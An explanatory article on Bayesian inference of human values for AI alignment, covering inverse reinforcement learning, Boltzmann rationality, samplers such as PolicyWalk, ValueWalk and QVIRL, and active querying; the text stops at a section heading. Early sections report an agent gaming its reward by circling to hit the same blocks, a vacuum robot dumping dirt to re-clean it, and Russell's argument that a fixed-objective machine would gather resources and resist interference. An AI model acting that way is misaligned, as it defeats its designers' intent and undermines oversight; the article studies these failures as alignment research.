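# Bayesian inference of human values and preferences as an approach to AI alignment

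## The problem of giving a machine human values

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people want them to. The obvious method is to write down what people want and have a machine pursue it. Because this easily goes wrong, researchers took up an alternative called Bayesian value inference. The machine starts with a probability distribution over what people might want, uses Bayes' theorem to update it based on what they do and say, and acts under the uncertainty that remains.

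### Objectives pursued to the letter

King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. He did want the gold, but he also wanted to be able to eat, which he took for granted and so didn't think to mention. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites the myth alongside a 1960 warning by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. Wiener wrote that anyone who starts a machine they cannot easily interfere with should be certain that its built-in aim is "the purpose which we really desire".

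Programmers have since repeated Midas's mistake. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent (a system that perceives and acts) that learned to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Its designers wanted it to finish the race quickly. DeepMind (2020) later explained that the agent earned reward during the race for hitting green blocks beside the track, and that the best way to collect a lot of reward was to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. The agent did this even though nothing had malfunctioned.

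Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in the essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that treating such cases as bugs and patching them one by one will not work. If Midas exempted food from his wish, he would still have to think of exempting his daughter. Russell uses the term "standard model" for the usual arrangement, in which people supply an objective and the machine optimises it. This model works in simulated chess, where winning is all that matters. Outside such settings, Russell sees very little chance that anyone can state an objective completely and correctly. He expects a capable enough machine with a fixed objective to gather resources and guard against interference, because both help it reach the objective.

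That argument rests on experience and plausibility, and no theorem backs the "very little chance". Control engineers have minimised hand-written cost functions for decades, and they could fairly reply that most of their systems work. But Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, noted that designers often tried one performance index after another until the result looked good. The real standard was the engineer's judgment, and the formula was adjusted until the machine's behaviour met it. This method works only if someone can see what the machine is doing, stop it and try again.

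### A robot, a dusty floor and a sleeping baby

Suppose two parents buy a robot vacuum, and their baby naps in the afternoon. Their *values* are the broad things they care about, such as the child's health or a pleasant home. A *preference* is a ranking of particular options. For example, they would rather leave the floor dusty during the nap than wake the baby. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, put goals between the two, since a value gives rise to different goals in different circumstances. They also reviewed 172 papers and found that the field uses "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. This does little harm to the mathematics, because the formulas contain only rankings. It does more harm when someone concludes that a machine has learned a person's values because it has learned which snack they choose.

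A *utility function* is a numerical ranking of outcomes by how much an agent prefers them. Suppose the parents assign 10 to a clean floor and a sleeping baby, 6 to a dusty floor and a sleeping baby, 2 to a clean floor and a crying baby, and 0 to a dusty floor and a crying baby. The sizes of these numbers matter as well as their order, because they affect which risks are worth taking. If vacuuming wakes the baby with probability $p$, it has an expected utility of $10(1-p) + 2p$, while leaving the dust has a certain utility of 6. The robot should therefore vacuum only if $p$ is below one half. If the 6 were a 9, the outcomes would be in the same order, but the threshold would drop to one eighth.

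A robot makes many choices in a row, and each affects the next. The standard description of such a task is a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a table of probabilities for which state follows from each state and action, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they arrive. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before. A *reward function* $R$ gives a number to each state or action, and the agent's aim is to collect as much of it as possible over time. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in every state. The worth of a policy, starting from state $s_0$, is the discounted reward it can expect to collect:

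$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s_0,a_0) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2) + \dots\right]$$

Textbooks call this quantity the "value" of the policy, a technical term unrelated to what the parents value. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) defines a Markov decision process without a reward function, and calls it a Markov decision *problem* once a reward function is added. The distinction is useful here because it separates out the reward function, which nobody knows how to write.

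Hadfield-Menell and colleagues borrow an example from Russell's textbook with Peter Norvig that shows why. Reward a vacuum robot for the act of cleaning up dirt, and its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, for ever. A toy version makes the arithmetic visible. The floor is either clean or dirty, and it starts dirty. At each step the robot can vacuum, wait, or tip out its dust bag, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The discounted totals come out like this:

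| Reward function | Vacuum once, then wait | Vacuum, tip out, vacuum again, and so on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point each time the robot picks up dirt | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| 1 point for each step that begins with a clean floor | 9.0 | 4.7 |

The flat and the robot's abilities are the same in both rows. Only the reward function differs, and this changes which policy scores higher. The reward function in the bottom row is better but still wrong, because it has no term for the baby, so a robot that maximises it will vacuum immediately at any hour.

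A utility function ranks whole outcomes, while a reward function assigns a reward at each step. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, points out in *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) that the choice between them makes no significant difference as long as either function can depend on the whole history of events.

### Bayes' theorem

If the parents cannot write the reward function down, the robot might work it out from evidence. Bayes' theorem is the rule for doing that. In words: the probability of a hypothesis after some evidence has come in is proportional to its probability beforehand, multiplied by how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. In symbols, for a hypothesis $h$ and evidence $e$:

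$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

$P(h)$ is the *prior*, $P(e \mid h)$ the *likelihood* and $P(h \mid e)$ the *posterior*. The denominator is the sum of likelihood times prior over all hypotheses, which makes the posteriors add up to one.

Take a lamp that fails to light. Its owner thinks that either the bulb has died, with probability 0.9, or the power is out, with probability 0.1. Then she notices that the fridge is silent. A fridge is certain to be silent in a power cut, but its motor also rests about half the time when the power is on. The posterior probability of a power cut is therefore

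$$\frac{1 \times 0.1}{1 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.9} \approx 0.18$$

Next she sees that the oven clock is dark. With the power on, that would happen perhaps one time in fifty. The old posterior of 0.18 becomes the new prior, the same sum gives 0.92, and she goes to look for candles. (The chain assumes that, once one knows whether the power is on, the fridge carries no further information about the clock.)

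Two features of this calculation cause most of the problems when the hypotheses are about human values. First, rain on the window is equally probable whether the bulb or the power has failed, so watching the rain for an hour would not have changed her probabilities. Second, she gave no probability to a blown main fuse, and a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever she observes. If the fuse is the real cause, each additional appliance she finds off will make her more confident in a power cut that didn't happen.

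To infer values, let the hypotheses be reward functions and let the evidence $D$ be what people do:

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R)\,P(R)$$

The likelihood is the probability that a person with particular values would behave in a particular way. This assumption about human behavior is often called the human model, and someone has to supply it.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), one of three methods that recur in the literature, infers a reward function from a person's behaviour, on the assumption that the person is pursuing that reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, derives behaviour from rewards.

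*Bayesian IRL* returns a posterior distribution over reward functions instead of a single best guess. If the parents' behaviour fits several explanations, the robot keeps all of them and assigns each a probability.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses human comparisons of outputs to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an output. It then trains an AI model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. RLHF learns from people's judgments of finished outputs, whereas IRL usually learns from demonstrations of a task.

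### Three questions that people run together

"Can a machine learn human values?" combines three questions about what people value, how a machine could find out, and what it should do with the answer. Progress on one can look like progress on all three.

What people value is a question partly for psychology and partly for ethics. McKinlay and colleagues describe a common division between normative alignment, deciding what values a system should follow, and technical alignment, getting it to follow them. They found much less work on the normative side. But inferring human values assumes that there are values to infer. When Shah described learning a utility function that captures what humans care about, one reader objected that different life experiences would produce a different person with different values. Shah conceded that anyone who believes this has good reason to think the search for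 a true human utility function is doomed. Another objection is that people contradict themselves too much to have a true utility function at all. Shah replied that one could in principle rank all possible sequences of actions, take the best, and find a utility function for which it is optimal. Another reader answered that "best" reintroduces the ethical question. That seems right, because Shah's construction shows that some function exists, but not whose standard determines the ranking or whether anyone could observe it.

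Finding out what people value requires both evidence and a model of how people behave. Shah separates *defining* the behaviour we want from *computing* it. The definition can assume infinite computing power and unlimited experiments on people, including simulated lives with false memories, but the problem is still not trivial. For example, a parent who leaves the robot running through the baby's nap may not mind the noise, or may have forgotten. To do better than people do by themselves, a machine needs some account of when they make mistakes, which more computing power does not provide.

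Designers must also decide how a machine should use what it learns about human values. A robot could use IRL to learn from people's morning behaviour that they want coffee, but, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put it, "we don't want the robot to want coffee!" They regard this as easy to fix in principle by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximising the *human's* reward, which it gets better at as it learns what that reward is. Another option is for the robot to copy people, but a robot that imitates the parents' sweeping will at best sweep as well as they do, whereas one that pursues their goal in sweeping might find a better way. In either case, a machine could know exactly what the parents want and still act on something else.

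### From control theory to Russell's three principles

Engineers posed the inference problem before AI researchers did. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked, for a restricted class of linear systems, which performance indices a given control rule would optimise. The next year Obermayer and Muckler applied this "inverse optimal control" to people, asking what a human operator steering a machine might be optimising. Their data were inconclusive, and they warned that any control system, even an unstable one, is optimal under some loss function. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, introduced the problem to machine learning as inverse reinforcement learning, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, supplied algorithms for it. They faced a version of the same difficulty, because many reward functions fit any observed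 policy, and they used rules of thumb to pick one. Ramachandran and Amir instead computed a probability distribution over the whole set. In 2011 Daniel Dewey applied similar thinking to hypothetical machines far more intelligent than people, proposing an agent that assigns probabilities to possible utility functions and maximises the expected value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then recast the problem as a game, now usually called an assistance game, between a human who knows the reward function and a robot that does not.

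Russell drew this work together in the book *Human Compatible* (2019), as three principles for building AI:

1. The machine has one objective, which is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the outset it is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Whatever it learns about them comes ultimately from human behaviour.

The second principle departs furthest from ordinary practice. Russell observes that AI researchers accepted in the 1980s that a machine cannot be certain about the state of the world or the effects of its actions, yet they mostly kept treating the objective as known. Uncertainty about the objective can matter when the machine is able to learn more about it. Russell grants that if no further evidence can arrive, the machine can average over the possible objectives and maximise the average. But if the robot doesn't know whether the parents mind the noise, asking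 the one in the next room may be better than acting on any average.

The first principle equates what people value with their preferences. This position is debatable, and Russell acknowledges that it leaves open how to weigh one person's preferences against another's, what to do about the preferences of evil people, and how to stop a machine from changing people's preferences to ones it can satisfy more easily.

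The third principle is the most practical of the three, and Bayesian IRL is the most direct attempt to carry it out. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) presents the method as a way to apply all three principles. The prior represents the machine's initial uncertainty, the demonstrations are the behaviour it learns from, and the machine uses the posterior to choose a policy that should score well on the demonstrator's unknown reward. The technique is still far from a general theory of anyone's values. IRL that infers a single reward function already works at scale, in Google Maps route-finding and in self-driving cars in heavy traffic. Versions that keep the full posterior have mostly handled small problems, and Bajgar and colleagues' system, tested on tasks such as Atari games, is the first such version to learn from raw pixels.

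## Inferring a reward function from behaviour

The simplest human model for Bayesian IRL assumes that people always choose the best option, so it can't account for mistakes. If a coffee lover picks up tea by mistake, the model gives that choice zero probability under the hypothesis "prefers coffee", which permanently rules that hypothesis out.

### Boltzmann rationality

Most researchers use a softer rule called *Boltzmann rationality*. People choose better options more often, with probability rising exponentially in the option's value. If a person with reward function $R$ picks option $c$ from a set of options $C$, then

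$$P(c \mid R, C) = \frac{e^{\beta R(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta R(c')}}$$

The *rationality coefficient* $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When $\beta$ is zero, they choose at random, and as it grows, their probability of choosing the best option approaches one.

Suppose a person prefers either coffee or tea, and values the preferred drink at 1 and the other at 0. A machine gives each hypothesis a prior probability of one half and sets $\beta$ to 1. A coffee lover then chooses coffee with probability $e/(e+1)$, or about 0.73, and a tea lover with probability 0.27. Seeing the person choose coffee once therefore raises the probability that they prefer coffee from 0.5 to 0.73. Each further choice of coffee multiplies the odds by $e$, so three in a row raise the probability to 0.95.

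If getting the coffee now requires an extra walk with a reward of $-1$, the trip is worth $1 - 1 = 0$ to a coffee lover, the same as taking the tea, so they go half the time. To a tea lover the trip is worth $-1$ and the tea 1, so they go only 12% of the time. Seeing the person choose coffee once now raises the probability of "prefers coffee" to $0.5/(0.5+0.12)$, or 0.81, because a choice that takes extra effort is stronger evidence of a preference. Taking the tea is weaker evidence because it is convenient, and it raises the probability of "prefers tea" only to 0.64. However long the walk, one trip can't raise "prefers coffee" above 0.88, because a very long walk isn't worthwhile under either hypothesis and would mostly look like a mistake.

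These numbers depend heavily on $\beta$. One free cup of coffee gives a posterior of 0.99 if $\beta$ is 5 and 0.52 if it is 0.1, and in most versions of Bayesian IRL the designer has to choose $\beta$ in advance. The exponential shape is also an assumption. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derived it for a person whose choices are, on average, within some fixed distance of the best option. Of all the ways to choose that fit this description, the Boltzmann formula is the most random, so it makes the fewest further assumptions. That is a good reason to use it as a default, but it isn't evidence that people's mistakes follow the formula.

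In a task with many steps, an action matters mainly for what it leads to. The first step towards the distant coffee earns nothing. So the formula needs the *action value* $Q^*(s,a)$, the total discounted reward a person can expect if they take action $a$ in state $s$ and act optimally from then on:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

Ramachandran and Amir multiply these probabilities over every observed state-action pair to get the likelihood of a whole demonstration. They assume that the person is always trying to maximise reward and never changes policy. Someone who orders tea once a month to see whether they have come to like it breaks both assumptions.

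The designer also has to choose a prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform distribution for a designer who knows nothing, one concentrated near zero for a world where most states don't matter, and one with peaks at the high and low ends for a task where the aim is to reach a goal. For adventure games they used a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring states, since a locked door stops mattering once the player has the treasure. This prior recovered the true rewards better than priors that treated each state separately. They also showed that Ng and Russell's older algorithm is implicitly Bayesian, because when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, it returns the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, which is sharply peaked.

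### Choosing a policy under the posterior

Suppose the machine has seen the person take one free cup of coffee and must now fetch them a drink. Averaged over the posterior, the expected reward is 0.73 for coffee and 0.27 for tea. If fetching coffee reduces the reward by 0.5, perhaps because the person has to wait, coffee's expected reward falls to 0.23. The machine should then bring tea, even though the person probably prefers coffee. A machine that kept only the most probable reward function would bring coffee. After the person takes a second cup, the posterior probability that they prefer coffee rises to 0.88, and the machine should bring coffee.

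Ramachandran and Amir proved that this averaging works for tasks of any length. For a fixed policy, the total expected reward is a weighted sum of the rewards in each state, where the weights depend on how often and how soon the policy visits that state. A policy's expected reward, averaged over the possible reward functions, therefore equals its expected reward under the average reward function. This means the machine can average the reward functions first and solve one ordinary planning problem, instead of comparing policies under thousands of reward functions. The resulting policy has the smallest expected loss.

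A designer may still want a machine to be more cautious than it would be if it planned with the average reward. Bajgar and colleagues give the example of a small grid in which the reward of every square but one is known, and the unknown square lies on the short route to the goal. The single demonstration available is consistent with both crossing that square and going round it. Under the average reward, the short cut is worth 8.0 and the detour 5.2, so the machine takes the short cut. If it instead scores the unknown square at two standard deviations below its average, the short cut's value drops to 2.7 and the machine takes the detour. The cautious rule lowers expected reward by 2.8 points but avoids the risk that the unknown square is much worse than average. The rule requires an estimate of uncertainty, which a single best guess at the reward does not provide.

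### Commands, corrections and off switches as choices

People reveal what they want in many ways besides demonstrating a task. Jeon and colleagues showed that one formula covers most of them, if the designer specifies which options the person had and what each option would mean for the robot's behaviour. They call the link from an option to behaviour *grounding*. A robot's route through a task is its *trajectory*, and an option's reward is the average reward of the trajectories it stands for.

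| What the person does | Options the person had | What an option means for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the better of two trajectories | The two trajectories | That trajectory |
| Demonstrates the task | Every possible trajectory | That trajectory |
| Pushes the robot's arm aside | Every possible push | The planned trajectory, bent smoothly through the new point |
| Gives a command such as "avoid the rug" | Every command the robot could understand | Any trajectory that obeys the command |
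| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Staying put for the rest of the task, or carrying on |

The robot vacuum from earlier has started up during the baby's nap. If the parents mind the noise, letting it run is worth $-2$ to them. If they don't mind, letting it run is worth 1. Stopping it is worth 0 either way. With equal priors and $\beta$ at 1, a parent who minds presses the off switch with probability 0.88, and one who doesn't mind presses it with probability 0.27. Pressing the switch therefore raises the probability that they mind from 0.5 to 0.77. Leaving the robot running lowers it to 0.14, so doing nothing is also evidence, provided that the parent noticed the robot.

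Commands show why the options matter. A robot can obey "Do not go into the water" by never moving, but a person who wanted it to stay still could have said so. The formula takes this into account by comparing the words the person used with the words they might have used. For praise and blame, Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished a learner relative to what they expected of it, so a scolding means that the learner did worse than expected, not necessarily that it did badly. The state of a room can also be evidence of what people want. If a carpet lies across the shortest path and nobody has walked on it, the people who live there probably want it kept clean.

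Since every signal has the same form, a robot can combine them by multiplying their likelihoods, with a separate $\beta$ for each kind of signal. It can also work out which kind to ask for. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tried, demonstrations were the most informative at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons became more useful later for fine adjustments. A comparison between two routes that both reach the goal, for example, doesn't show how much the person cares about the goal. The person's choice of signal is also informative. Someone who hits the off switch when they could have nudged the robot's arm probably thought a nudge wouldn't be enough.

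Nobody observes most of these sets of options, which is the method's weak point. Suppose the café had run out of tea. Everyone would have chosen coffee whatever they preferred, so the posterior should stay at 0.5, but a machine that assumes there was tea moves to 0.73 and becomes more confident with every cup. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk and warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person could end up with a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

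### Why the computation is hard

The coffee example has two candidate reward functions, but a grid of 100 squares with an unknown reward on each has infinitely many, each a list of 100 numbers. Researchers can't add up likelihood times prior over all of them, so they draw samples from the posterior instead.

Ramachandran and Amir used a standard technique, Markov chain Monte Carlo. The program starts from a random reward function and proposes a small change to it. If the new candidate is more probable given the evidence, the program accepts it. If it is less probable, the program accepts it with a probability equal to the new candidate's probability divided by the current one's. Over a long run, the program visits each region of the space in proportion to its posterior probability, so the candidates it visits serve as a sample from the posterior. The denominator in Bayes' theorem is the same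 for both candidates and cancels out of the ratio, so the program never needs to compute it.

However, each step requires a lot of computation. The program needs the action values to calculate a candidate's likelihood, and to get them it must work out the best way to behave if that candidate were the true reward function. This is the full planning problem that ordinary reinforcement learning tries to solve, and the sampler may have to solve it thousands of times.

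Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, saves some of this work by storing the best policy for the current candidate. As long as that policy stays optimal, the action values are weighted sums of the rewards. The program replans only when another action becomes better than the policy's choice, and then a few adjustments to the old policy are usually enough. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states and simulated experts, the method came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and its policies lost less reward.

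Ramachandran and Amir also proved that, with a uniform prior, the number of steps the sampler needs grows only with the square of the number of states. The proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink as the number of states grows. Because the likelihood depends on $\beta$ multiplied by the rewards, shrinking the rewards while keeping $\beta$ fixed amounts to assuming a less reliable expert. The posterior is then flatter and simpler to explore, so the proof covers an easier case. They consider the requirement harmless because multiplying all rewards by a constant doesn't change the best policy, but it does change the likelihood.

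Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid most of the planning. Getting from rewards to action values is hard, but the reverse takes one line:

$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation, so subtracting the continuation leaves the reward. If an action is worth 8, the best action in the next state is worth 5, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, then the immediate reward is $8 - 4.5 = 3.5$. ValueWalk therefore proposes action values instead of rewards. It computes the likelihood directly from the action values, and uses the subtraction to recover the reward for computing the prior. Because every part of this calculation is smooth, ValueWalk can also use the slope of the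 posterior to take long steps that still land on probable candidates.

ValueWalk's speed advantage over PolicyWalk grows with the size of the problem. On a grid of 9 squares, PolicyWalk took 0.86 seconds for each effectively independent sample and ValueWalk took 0.20. On a grid of 144 squares, PolicyWalk took 246 seconds and ValueWalk took 0.77. Part of the difference comes from ValueWalk's longer steps, since a version of PolicyWalk that also used longer steps took 18 seconds. Bajgar and colleagues checked on the smallest grid that the two methods produced matching posteriors.

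ValueWalk also handles states that vary continuously, which earlier samplers could not. It was tested on balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a simulated spacecraft. The fastest earlier competitor was AVRIL, which Alex Chan and Mihaela van der Schaar published in 2021. ValueWalk reached nearly expert performance from fewer demonstrations, but it took 2 to 19 hours, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL.

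### Q-based Variational IRL

AVRIL is fast because it uses *variational inference*. It assumes that the posterior has a convenient shape, such as a bell curve, and adjusts the curve to fit instead of collecting samples. But it keeps only a single best guess of the action values, and because the rewards are tied to that guess, it greatly understates the uncertainty in the rewards.

Q-based Variational IRL (QVIRL), which Bajgar and colleagues published in August 2026, combines the speed of variational inference with ValueWalk's focus on action values. A neural network takes in a state and an action and returns a bell curve for the action's value, along with the information needed to calculate how any two values vary together. These correlations matter because adding the same amount to every action value in a state doesn't change how probable the expert's choices are, so the demonstrations can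 determine the differences between values but not their overall level.

The program then converts action values to rewards with the same equation as ValueWalk. The conversion takes a maximum, and the maximum of several bell curves is not a bell curve, so Bajgar and colleagues use an approximation from 1961. It takes the curves two at a time and replaces each maximum with a bell curve of about the right centre and width. Training adjusts the network so that the expert's actions become probable while the implied rewards stay close to the prior.

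Bajgar and colleagues first tested whether QVIRL's uncertainty can be trusted. They generated 100 random grids of 64 squares, gave the program five demonstrations of at most five steps on each, and used ValueWalk's samples as the reference. A well-calibrated method's 90% intervals should contain the true reward about 90% of the time. QVIRL's did so for 90% of squares and ValueWalk's for 89%, but AVRIL's for only 52%. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and perfect behaviour 100, policies based on the average reward scored 75 with ValueWalk, 71 with QVIRL and $-22$ with AVRIL.

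This is good evidence that QVIRL approximates the posterior well, but not evidence about the human model, because the simulation matched the learner's assumptions. The program drew the true rewards from essentially the same distribution as the learner's prior, and the simulated expert followed the Boltzmann formula with the same $\beta$ that the learner assumed. Exact Bayesian inference is calibrated by construction under those conditions.

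QVIRL then learned to land the simulated spacecraft and to drive on a simulated highway. It reached expert-like performance with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, behaviour cloning (plain imitation of the expert's actions) and IQ-Learn (a strong method that learns a single estimate of the action values). The other methods caught up when given more demonstrations.

For the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders, the input was the raw pixels on the screen. Each method learned from 20 demonstrations by an AI player. The average scores were:

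| Method | Pong | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 19.1 | 597 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | 658 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | 740 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | 701 |

QVIRL roughly matches IQ-Learn, and the gaps between them are within the noise. Tracking uncertainty therefore no longer reduces performance much in games like these, but it doesn't improve it either. Its value has to come from how a machine uses the uncertainty, and one of the obvious uses helped little in this test. When Bajgar and colleagues had QVIRL plan for the worst tenth of plausible reward functions on the random grids, its true score fell from 71 to 67, while its performance in those worst cases rose only from 49.0 to 49.7. They suspect that QVIRL captures the extremes of the posterior less accurately than the middle.

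### Choosing what to ask

A machine's uncertainty about the reward function is especially useful for deciding what to ask. People have limited time, and the situations in which a machine most needs guidance, such as a near-collision on the road, may rarely occur in ordinary demonstrations. In *active learning*, the machine picks the situation and the person shows what they would do in it.

The situations where a person's behaviour is hardest to predict are not always the most useful ones to ask about. If a machine offers someone two identical cups of coffee, it can't predict which one they will take, and it learns nothing from the choice. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) showed in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a method from 2023 can keep asking about uninformative situations like this. They built a grid with a "jail" square that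 nobody can leave. All actions there are equally good, so the simulated expert acts at random. The 2023 method asked for a demonstration from the jail every time and never learned the task.

The remedy is to measure *expected information gain*, the average amount by which an answer would reduce the machine's uncertainty. The two cups of coffee score zero on this measure. Bajgar and colleagues offer two versions. Reward-EIG targets uncertainty about the reward function, which suits a scientist who wants to know what motivates an animal or a driver. PAC-EIG targets uncertainty about whether the machine's current policy is making serious mistakes. If the machine already knows that lava is bad enough to avoid, Reward-EIG may still lead it to ask exactly how bad lava is, while PAC-EIG leads it to ask about something else.

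PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A policy meets this standard if, with probability at least $1-\delta$ under the posterior, its expected reward falls short of the best possible by less than $\epsilon$. Bajgar and colleagues prove that PAC-EIG gets there. As long as no policy meets the standard, there must be some state where the machine's choice might be fine but has a real chance of being badly wrong. A Boltzmann-rational expert behaves differently in those two cases, so watching the expert in that state yields at least a certain minimum of information:

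$$\frac{\delta\left(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\right)^2}{4|A|^2(|A|-1)^3|S|}$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. The machine's initial uncertainty is finite, so dividing it by the minimum gain gives an upper limit on the expected number of demonstrations. This was the first such guarantee for active IRL with an expert who makes mistakes.

The limit is very loose. For a grid of 100 squares with five actions, $\beta$ at 4, a discount factor of 0.9, and $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.1, it is about nine trillion demonstrations. In practice, on random grids of the same size, 50 queries, each about a single state, were often enough to meet the standard with a variant of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to the states the policy visits. The proof mainly shows that the method can't get stuck the way the 2023 method did.

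In the jail grid, PAC-EIG and Reward-EIG both found an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 random versions. The weighted variant did best on the 100-square grids, where the task could start from only two squares and most of the grid was irrelevant. On smaller grids where the task could start anywhere, Reward-EIG and the policy-focused method did about equally well, and an older method that chooses questions about the states with the greatest risk of loss roughly matched them. Choosing questions with the policy in mind seems to help when much of what a machine could learn is irrelevant to the task.

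All of these experiments had a finite number of states, but QVIRL has since extended active learning beyond that limit. In the spacecraft task, Bajgar and colleagues used QVIRL to choose the starting points for new demonstrations, and it learned much faster than with random starting points. On small grids, QVIRL's queries were nearly as good as ValueWalk's, whereas AVRIL, whose estimates were overconfident, stopped improving after about 10 queries.

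A machine can also choose the environment in which the expert performs the task, much as a driving simulator can change the state of the road. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The coffee example shows why it helps, since seeing whether someone still goes for coffee when the walk gets longer reveals how much they want it. The learner first cycles through all the available environments, then picks the one it expects to learn most from about the parts of the reward it is still unsure of. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. Villin and colleagues use a single estimate with a margin of error instead of a full posterior, but the principle for choosing questions is much the same.

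### How far this is from human values

The experts in the experiments of Bajgar's three papers were all programs that knew the rules of their world, had one fixed reward function, and in nearly every case made mistakes in exactly the way the learner assumed. This is a reasonable way to test an algorithm, because the true reward is known and anyone can check the answer, but it removes most of what makes human values hard to infer.

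Bajgar and colleagues relaxed one of these conditions by giving QVIRL the wrong $\beta$. They created experts ranging from random to optimal and trained the learner on each with every value of $\beta$. With a single demonstration, the learner did best when it assumed the expert was less reliable than it was, because this kept it from inferring too much from a few actions. With more demonstrations, using the true value mattered more. They advise erring on the side of underestimating the expert's rationality. This helps when only the value of $\beta$ is wrong, but not when people's mistakes follow a different pattern from the one the formula describes.

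People also differ in their preferences. If a machine pools the choices of a coffee lover and a tea lover, it may infer one person with no preference, which is wrong about both. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, address this with a prior that does not fix the number of types of people. They tested their program on 20 simulated walks on a grid of 100 squares with coloured objects. Half were by agents that liked red and avoided blue, and half by agents with the opposite taste. The program sorted all 20 correctly. When the researchers added a third type that liked black, its sorting scored only 0.48 to 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One of the grids had no blue objects, so the agents that liked blue could only show that they disliked red, and their walks looked much like those of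 the agents that liked black. Katupilla and Lakshminath conclude that the sorting was limited by how differently the types behaved, and that adjusting the prior did not help.

The gap in scale is just as large. In these experiments a reward function is a number for each square, a weight for each colour, or the score of a video game. The parents with the robot vacuum care about things such as their child's health, their marriage and whether they are being fair to the neighbours. Nobody has a list of the states in which those things are at stake, or a simulator for them. The evidence is also harder to interpret, because an observed act may not reflect a preference at all. A person might walk to the distant café because they wrongly believe the near one is closed, and every method here would infer that they love the distant café's coffee.

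## Inferring beliefs, biases and values together

The mistaken walk to the distant café shows that an act is evidence about someone's values only when combined with an assumption about their beliefs. Standard IRL assumes that people know the facts. The alternative is to infer their beliefs and values together.

Each hypothesis then becomes a pair, made up of a reward function $R$ and a set of beliefs $B$. If the two are independent beforehand, the posterior after an action $a$ is

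$$P(R, B \mid a) \propto P(a \mid R, B)\,P(R)\,P(B)$$

The likelihood is now the probability that someone with reward function $R$ and beliefs $B$ would do $a$, whether or not $B$ is true. Summing the posterior over all possible beliefs gives the probability of each reward function.

### A can of anchovies

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think that the can contains tuna. Suppose that these are the only possibilities, that the prior probability that he wants anchovies is 0.10, and that he has a 5% chance of mixing up the cans. The posterior probability that he wants anchovies is

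$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.10}{0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.90} \approx 0.68$$

If the machine has good reason to think that Ben hates anchovies, the prior might be 0.01. The posterior then rises only to 0.16, and the machine should suspect a mistake.

The same calculation gives a probability for Ben's belief. Someone who wants tuna takes anchovies only by mistake, so the probability that Ben thinks he is holding tuna is 0.32 with the first prior and 0.84 with the second. Evidence about the belief also changes the conclusion about the value. If Ben reads the label before he puts the can in his basket, and this cuts the chance of a mistake to 1%, the probability that he wants anchovies rises from 0.16 to 0.50 with the second prior.

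Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes but treats them as random. Suppose Ben buys anchovies three weeks in a row. If he had a separate 5% chance of picking them up by mistake each week, three mistakes in a row would be so unlikely that the probability that he wants anchovies would rise from a prior of 0.01 to 0.99. But if Ben has misunderstood the picture on the can, he will make the same mistake every week, so three cans are no better evidence than one and the probability stays at 0.16. A machine that treats a lasting false belief as random error will become more and more confident in the wrong answer.

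### How people infer what others want

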